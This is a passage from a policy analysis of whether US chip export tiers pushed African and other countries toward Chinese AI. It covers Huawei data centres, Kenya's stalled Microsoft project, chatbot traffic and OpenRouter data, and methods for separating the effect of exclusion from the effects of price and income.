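In October 2023, BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to a wider group of countries, including Egypt. Kenya and Morocco faced no restriction. The tier rule would have given small Egyptian buyers easier terms.

Huawei opened a cloud region in Cairo in May 2024, seven months after the licence requirement began, and has since explored Egypt as a market for its Ascend chips. This fits the exclusion argument, but Egypt's first large AI data centre uses Nvidia chips. *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the two companies launched it in September 2026 to rent computing power to businesses and government bodies. The licence requirement may have encouraged Egypt to talk to Huawei, but it did not stop the country from choosing American chips.

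### Muted reactions to the tier rule

The tier rule drew little public reaction in Africa. No African government or African Union body is known to have protested it prominently, perhaps because the rule was withdrawn before any of them had a chip order it could block.

In *A new technology Cold War*, one of the few early responses to the rule, the South African lawyer Adams warned that it could widen the gap between Africa and the top tier. Adams advised African countries to build up their own computing and find other partners, and named India, Brazil and the Middle East as candidates, but did not include China.

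Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues argue in *Take the Train* (March 2026) that American restrictions deepen Africa's digital divide and will make it hard for many countries to buy the compute they need. They treat the tiers as still in force, although Washington had stopped applying the rule ten months earlier. Their error shows that a ranking can keep worrying people after it has stopped limiting anyone. But they give as much attention to electricity, bank cards and exchange rates as to chip controls.

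African governments have expressed a broader concern about American technology. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published draft AI policies since January 2025 that treat dependence on large American firms as a strategic weakness, according to Developments Today's *A sovereignty push is colliding with infrastructure reality*, which cites Rest of World. South Africa reached a similar conclusion in a draft that it withdrew in April 2026 because AI tools had invented some of the citations. The same month, the African Union's Peace and Security Council discussed the need for Africa to control its own AI, according to the Institute for Security Studies. A country that runs its public services on Amazon's cloud has reason to worry about dependence regardless of US chip policy, though these governments may well have had the tier rule in mind too.

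### What Huawei had built by 2024

For years before the tier rule, Huawei's sales pitch to African governments was that they would control their own data. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) argues that this pitch confuses where data is stored with who controls the equipment. It still attracted governments that kept their records on servers abroad.

**Senegal** opened a national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, in June 2021, built with Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan. It stores government records and runs public services. President Macky Sall ordered the state to move its data there from foreign servers.

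**Kenya** signed an agreement in April 2019 for Huawei to build a data centre and related systems at Konza, a planned technology city south-east of Nairobi. The contract was worth 17.5 billion shillings (about $173 million) and came with cheap Chinese finance. Government agencies now use the centre for storage and cloud services. Kenya has had trouble repaying China, but mostly for a railway that it borrowed about $5 billion to build, nearly thirty times the value of the Konza contract.

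Huawei opened a cloud region in Johannesburg in March 2019, the same month Microsoft opened its own regions in South Africa. Huawei paid for its region as a commercial investment, so the state took on no loan. Egypt's cloud region was also a commercial project.

These centres gave Huawei local staff, official contacts and customers, which would help it sell AI later. But Huawei would first have to add new chips, cooling and power to the centres.

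American chip restrictions do not predict where Huawei built data centres. Georgetown University's *Huawei Helping or Hindering African Countries Secure Their Data Sovereignty* lists finished or planned ones in Zimbabwe, which was in the barred tier, and in Tanzania, Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria and Cameroon, which were not.

Surveillance has caused more controversy than debt has. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied it, and Huawei, which had supplied equipment there, denied involvement. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied this too. Governments kept buying from Huawei anyway. Some may have wanted the surveillance, and others may have thought the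 alternative was little better. TechCabal Insights' *Africa’s AI sovereignty problem is really an energy problem* points out that American law can also compel cloud companies to hand over data.

### Microsoft and G42 in Kenya

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in Kenya's Rift Valley. The Biden administration had arranged the deal, partly to counter Chinese influence in East Africa. The data centre was supposed to open by May 2026, but by then the developers had not broken ground, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

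Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, saying the project would need a third of Kenya's 3,000 megawatts and that switching it on would mean cutting off half the country. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 1,000 megawatts could power about 714,000 chips, which would cost about $18 billion, so he must have been describing a much later stage than the $1 billion first phase. He was also promoting a plan to raise $38 billion, partly for power plants, and the data centre was a useful example of why Kenya needed more power.

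Money seems to have been at least as important. Officials told Semafor that Kenya's Treasury had refused to approve the funding. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya data center stalls over disagreements on power capacity*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft wanted the government to guarantee payments for a certain amount of capacity every year. At Konza, Huawei had offered a loan that let Kenya pay over many years. A finance ministry short of cash could easily prefer such a loan to a yearly purchase commitment, even if the loan cost more in the end.

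American controls may have slowed the project a little. Khusoko, a Kenyan business site, reports that G42's links to China delayed security clearance for the chips. If so, Kenya's tier under the American rules did not cause the delay.

A senior official at Kenya's information ministry insisted that the plan had "not failed or withdrawn", according to PC Gamer's *We would need to shut off power for half the country*. In September 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project. A month later, Microsoft was reportedly closing its engineering operations in Nairobi (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*).

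If Kenya now relies more on Huawei, the tier rule will have had little to do with it. An American project that Washington strongly supported was not built because it lacked electricity and public funding.

### South Africa relies mainly on American suppliers

South Africa has the continent's largest data centre market and was the only African country where the Oxford census of large public clouds found AI chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all have cloud regions there. Microsoft plans to spend another 5.4 billion rand (about $300 million) by the end of 2027, after an earlier 20.4 billion. The new local systems from Cassava and Stratos Lab also use Nvidia chips. The University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) describes a shared GPU cluster for African researchers under a British and Canadian programme.

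Even so, Huawei is a substantial competitor. It runs three data centres in South Africa and helped build much of the country's fibre network, according to *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* (Adams, 2026). In 2025, a Huawei cloud executive offered African technology companies DeepSeek's model bundled with Huawei's cloud and storage, reportedly for over 90% less than rival products in some cases.

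South Africa and Kenya were in the same tier, and both had Huawei equipment. American cloud companies invested much more in South Africa, despite its history of power cuts, because it already had paying customers, large data centres and better network connections. Because both American and Chinese companies supply South Africa, businesses there can compare offers, which most African buyers can't do locally.

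### Why African developers use Chinese models

Few African developers have explained publicly why they chose DeepSeek or Qwen. Most of the evidence is about the conditions they work in, the products they release and what suppliers tell them.

Price is the obvious reason, although Huawei's 90% figure comes from a sales pitch and not from a customer. Exchange rates make it worse. Cloud companies usually charge in dollars, so a Nigerian start-up's bill rises in naira whenever the currency falls. Language can raise the bill again, because many African languages, like Thai, take more tokens than English. If a service in Amharic needs three times as many tokens and the local currency loses half its value, the cost in local money rises

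3 × 2 = 6 times.

A cheap model makes such a bill easier to bear.

Many people also can't pay a foreign cloud company. Manouan and colleagues cite a 2021 World Bank survey in which an average of 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had credit cards. Mobile money is far more common, but large cloud companies barely accept it. This favours free apps and downloads over paid services, including DeepSeek's paid interface. It doesn't specifically favour China, since Meta and Google give away models too.

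Slow connections to distant data centers matter little when a chatbot's answers are written. Manouan and colleagues cite round trips of 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud region, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. A person waiting several seconds for a written answer won't notice the difference. The delay can spoil a spoken conversation, though, and a connection that drops is a good reason to run a small model locally. At four bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops and on the chips Google lends through Colab. A developer without a credit card can therefore experiment with a Chinese model on American hardware at no charge.

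African teams have released products built on both Chinese and American models, with no consistent preference for either. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, built its Sunflower models for Uganda's languages on Alibaba's Qwen3. Nigeria's government-backed N-ATLaS, which handles Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, uses Meta's Llama. Uganda and Nigeria were both in the middle tier for chip access.

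The default chatbot on a Chinese phone may matter more to ordinary users than access to compute or Huawei networks. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, from the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies, says Chinese companies, led by the phone maker Transsion, dominate the African market for cheap devices.

American companies have begun to compete on the same terms. In October 2026 Cassava Technologies announced that it would host Nvidia's open Nemotron models in Africa (*Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*). African companies can now rent an American open model from a local supplier. If they still prefer Qwen at a similar price, Qwen's quality will be a better explanation than lack of access to American models.

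## Separating the effect of exclusion from price and access

Chinese AI has gained users in India, Malaysia, Brazil and Africa since January 2025. How much of this growth American policy caused depends on how much Chinese technology these countries would have adopted if Washington had never ranked them for chip access. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate it from comparisons.

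If the tiers pushed countries toward Chinese AI, Chinese suppliers should have gained most while the tier rule looked likely to apply, and more in Tier 2 than in Tier 1. They should also have gained most in chips, the product the rule restricted, and in countries that wanted more chips than the cap allowed.

### A rule and a new model one week apart

BIS released the tier rule on 13 January 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Any rise in Chinese AI use early that year therefore has two possible causes. Monthly statistics can show how use changed afterwards, but they can't separate the effects of events a week apart.

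The most useful monthly figures come from a RAND study, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026). It uses Similarweb's web traffic estimates for visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services between April 2024 and August 2025. In the table, the visit figures for May and August are the Chinese share multiplied by total visits.

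| Month | Visits to Chinese services | Chinese share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 136 million | 3% |
| February 2025 | 763 million | 13% |
| May 2025 | about 620 million | 8% |
| August 2025 | about 500 million | 6% |

The Chinese share fell by five points between February and May, when exporters still expected to have to comply with the rule and fear of exclusion should have been growing as the deadline approached. Curiosity about a new chatbot explains the sudden peak and decline much better than fear of exclusion does. Misra and colleagues also found sharp increases in AI use after big product launches, including DeepSeek's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that DeepSeek became the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including India and Brazil, within weeks of its release. A limit on orders of more than 1,700 H100s was surely not why people downloaded a free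 app.

This tells us little about governments and large companies, which take longer to choose suppliers.

Two possible causes also coincided in June 2026, when Washington's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 just after the Chinese developer Zhipu had released GLM-5.2, a strong new open model. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, suggested that the order could greatly help Chinese open models, while Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, pointed out the timing of Zhipu's release. Comparing American customers with foreign ones would help to separate the effect of the order from that of the release. Both groups lost Fable and Mythos, but only foreign customers had reason to fear that Washington would single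 them out again.

### RAND on price, language and diplomacy

Wang and Siler-Evans considered three reasons why people might choose a Chinese chatbot, and concluded that none of them explained the pattern.

In July 2025, Chinese developers typically charged between a sixth and a quarter of what American developers charged for API access. But all the main services had a free version, and about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so most visitors never encountered the price difference.

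Chinese developers had also largely caught up in the number of languages they said their models supported. Alibaba's Qwen went from 26 languages to 119 between versions, while ChatGPT supported between 50 and 75. These counts are the developers' own claims, and a model listed as supporting Hausa may still write it badly.

To measure diplomacy, the researchers searched embassy websites for announcements about cooperation on AI. They found 401 from China and 304 from the United States between 2015 and May 2025. China's announcements also involved more partners, 1,257 to 473, counting a country each time it appeared. The researchers doubted that this diplomacy much influenced people choosing a free chatbot.

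All three conclusions rest on reasoning about what users probably notice. The study did not test, for example, whether countries with more embassy announcements went on to use more Chinese AI. Its own explanation is that Chinese chatbots were not good enough to compete until R1, and that people could then try a competitive one for free.

Price could still matter a great deal to companies. The website figures leave out phone apps, programming interfaces and downloaded models, which are the main ways companies use Chinese AI. Even among chatbot users, income made some difference. In 2024 the Chinese share had almost no correlation with a country's GDP per head (r = −0.04). After R1 it was higher in poorer countries (r = −0.25), and this remained true after the researchers accounted for political freedom and each country's Chinese share in 2024. Squaring the correlation gives

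0.25² ≈ 0.06,

so income by itself accounts for about 6% of the variation between countries. The researchers thought closeness to China also mattered. They did not include a country's tier in the analysis, so the remaining variation could contain a tier effect. Adding it would be easy.

### Chinese models in Tier 1 countries

The Chinese share of visits rose in all 135 countries. It rose from 0.4% to 4.4% even in the United States, so people tried Chinese AI without being excluded from American technology.

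American companies moved further toward Chinese models, but later. Chinese models processed 4.5% of the tokens that companies bought through OpenRouter in the first half of 2025 and at least 30% in every week since 8 February 2026, according to Park at Forkast, a news site. The share was therefore small while the tier rule was pending and rose sharply about nine months after Washington withdrew it, even though the United States has the best access to American AI. DoorDash's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the company gives simpler coding work to Kimi because the results are better and cheaper.

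Companies elsewhere in Tier 1 have made similar choices. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Toronto-based Thomson Reuters has moved some document review from Claude to a model built on Qwen. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) names the German company Siemens as another user of Chinese models.

Spending data suggest a smaller change. Nolan cites figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. Among those that bought AI in July 2026, only 6.1% paid for platforms that offer open models, up from 4.5% in January, while 43.5% paid Anthropic. But *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 10.1% of the revenue from programming work on OpenRouter in November, second to Claude Opus 5.5 with 22%. Programming is the largest category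 of spending on OpenRouter.

Europe allows a closer comparison because the rule put similar neighbours in different tiers. Germany, Spain and Finland were in Tier 1, while Austria, Portugal and Estonia were in Tier 2. If a low tier by itself pushed people toward Chinese AI, Austrians should have used more of it than Germans. But Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found that DeepSeek use stayed low in Europe generally. Use was also minimal in South Korea (Tier 1) and Israel (Tier 2), which Microsoft attributes to strong existing alternatives in both countries. RAND also found only small gains for Chinese AI in most of South Asia, although India was in Tier 2.

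These countries are mostly friendly with Washington, so a non-aligned government might react differently to the same ranking. Some Tier 1 governments also tried to limit the use of DeepSeek on security grounds, and ClickOrlando names Australia, Germany and the United States among them. Part of any gap between the tiers could therefore come from restrictions on Chinese AI in Tier 1 rather than from chip access in Tier 2.

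### A difference-in-differences example

Economists often deal with this kind of problem by subtracting the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average Chinese share of chatbot use changed as follows. All numbers in the table are invented.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
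| Tier 2 | 3% | 14% | 11 points |

The rise in Tier 1 stands for what R1 would have done anywhere. The estimated effect of being in Tier 2 is then

11 − 3 = 8 points.

This is correct only if both groups would have risen equally without the tiers. Suppose instead that the tiers had no effect, and that R1 raised the Chinese share by 3 points in every rich country and 13 points in every poorer one. All the Tier 1 countries are rich. If a fifth of Tier 2 countries are rich and the rest are poorer, the average rise in Tier 2 is

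0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 13 = 11 points.

The table would look exactly the same, but income would explain all 8 points.

Researchers usually check that the two groups followed the same trend before the policy, but that check could mislead them here. RAND found no link between income and Chinese share in 2024, when few people outside China used Chinese chatbots, so a difference between rich and poor countries might not have shown up until R1 was released.

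The answer also depends on whether one measures growth in percentage points or as a multiple. In RAND's figures, the Chinese share rose from 5.1% to 35.3% in Yemen, a Tier 2 country. That is a rise of 30 percentage points, compared with 4 in the United States. But the share grew elevenfold in the United States and only sevenfold in Yemen.

Comparing rich countries only with other rich countries removes most of the income problem. In the invented example, this gives the correct answer, 3 − 3 = 0. But Tier 1 contained no poor countries, so Kenya can't be compared with a Tier 1 country of similar income.

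Comparing African countries in Tier 3 with neighbours outside it could partly separate the effect of exclusion from that of income. The rule changed little for Zimbabwe but would have put a new cap on neighbouring Zambia. If Chinese suppliers gained more in Zambia than in Zimbabwe during 2025, income would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison works less well for embargoed countries where people struggle to get American chatbots, since R1 would have had extra appeal there regardless of the rule.

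### Gains by layer

Chinese suppliers gained least in the layer that the tier rule restricted most.

| Layer | Limits affecting Tier 2 under the tier rule | Chinese gains abroad since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Caps on large orders | Very small; no known contract with a named foreign buyer |
| Cloud services | Limits on how much computing power American companies could install | Unclear; the main known regions opened earlier |
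| Open models | None | Large |
| Chatbots | None on ordinary use | A sharp rise, partly reversed by August 2025 |

If buyers had simply replaced missing American chips with Chinese ones, one would expect the opposite. But Huawei had so few chips to spare that it could hardly have gained much abroad, whatever the demand. The chip figures are therefore good evidence that tiers did not cause a large switch in 2025 or 2026, but we can infer little from them about whether buyers would have liked to switch.

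A shortage in one layer can also change choices in another. A company without enough chips for a large model might download a small one, and a government that resents American control might prefer an open model. But neither would have to choose a Chinese one. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* quotes Bright Simons, of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, as saying that Africans who can't afford expensive products have to use Meta's Llama or Chinese models.

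A better test would be whether Chinese models make up a larger share of open-model downloads in Tier 2 countries than in equally rich Tier 1 countries. Hugging Face could probably run this test if its logs record where each download came from.

### Countries close to the cap

If exclusion drove adoption, the six countries CSIS expected the cap to hurt most, such as Malaysia and the Emirates, should have moved furthest toward China. In chips, only Malaysia is known to have come close to choosing Huawei for a large state project. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India committed to far more American hardware.

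For chatbots the pattern is almost the reverse. DeepSeek did unusually well in Africa, where few countries were likely to reach the cap. Yemen had one of the largest increases in RAND's data, although it was divided by civil war and was not going to order 50,000 H100s. RAND's regional results also show large gains in much of the Middle East, so some countries with high chip demand may have moved too, but their use of a free chatbot would be weak evidence of a chip shortage.

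A handful of countries is too few to settle the question statistically. Suppose someone ranks Malaysia, India, Brazil and Kenya by how close they were to the cap, and again by how far they moved toward Chinese technology. Four countries can be ranked in 24 different orders, so the two rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time. Malaysia's demand for chips also came partly from Chinese customers, so its closeness to the cap and its ties to China share a cause.

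The November 2026 rule offers a better test, because buyers in five countries now need licences. Researchers can compare Brazil with Colombia, or Thailand with the Philippines. BIS filed the rule for public inspection only three days before it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster, so buyers had little time to stock up once they knew the terms. But BIS chose the five countries for their diversion risk, so they may already have been doing more business with Chinese companies, and that business might have grown even without the rule.

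In the week the rule took effect, the leading Chinese models' call volume on OpenRouter fell by 6.7%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Neither this fall nor a rise of the same size in the next few weeks would show that chip licences affect the popularity of Chinese models.

### Distrust and later purchases

Even a perfect comparison of 2024 with 2026 could miss the damage that Smith and other critics feared most. A ministry that lost faith in American suppliers in January 2025 may have a contract that runs until 2029. Suppose that contracts last five years, that a fifth of them expire each year, and that distrust makes 10% of buyers switch when theirs expires. After one year, the share of all contracts that have moved is

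0.2 × 0.1 = 2%.

After two years it is 4%, which would be hard to notice while new models and falling prices are changing the market much faster. After five years it is 10%.

Distrust of American suppliers in Tier 1 countries would also hide part of the effect. After the order against Anthropic, politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called for more control over their access to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. All four countries had been in Tier 1. If German and Indian companies both became 5 percentage points more likely to avoid American suppliers, subtracting one rise from the other would give zero. Zero would correctly measure the effect of ranking countries, but it would badly understate how much American unpredictability drives companies away.

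Better data could separate these effects. For government purchases, the most useful would be procurement records, especially if they included losing bids. If Telekom Malaysia chose Huawei over a cheaper Nvidia system that already had a licence, neither price nor current access would explain the choice well. If no American supplier could promise a delivery date, the licence requirement would be a likely cause. Researchers could also compare tender documents from before and after January 2025 to see whether ministries had begun to ask for a second supplier.

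BIS could compare the chip orders it refuses with what the same buyers install later. Suppose it refuses licences for 10,000 H100s, and within two years those buyers install Ascend chips with the computing power of 2,000 H100s. Chinese suppliers would have replaced at most 20% of the refused computing power, and less if some buyers had planned to try Ascend anyway. BIS knows which orders it refused, but it would need Huawei's delivery records or inspections of data centres to find out what the buyers installed.

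Surveys could measure distrust before it affects a purchase. Researchers could show government and company buyers pairs of hypothetical offers, randomly varying the price, the quality, the supplier's country and the risk of being cut off. This would be more reliable than asking officials whether the tiers offended them, which would invite diplomatic answers. If buyers accepted a 5% annual risk of losing access to an American system only when it was 20% cheaper, that discount would be a direct estimate of what the risk costs American suppliers. Repeating the survey in Brazil and Colombia for several years would show whether the discount grows faster where buyers need a licence.
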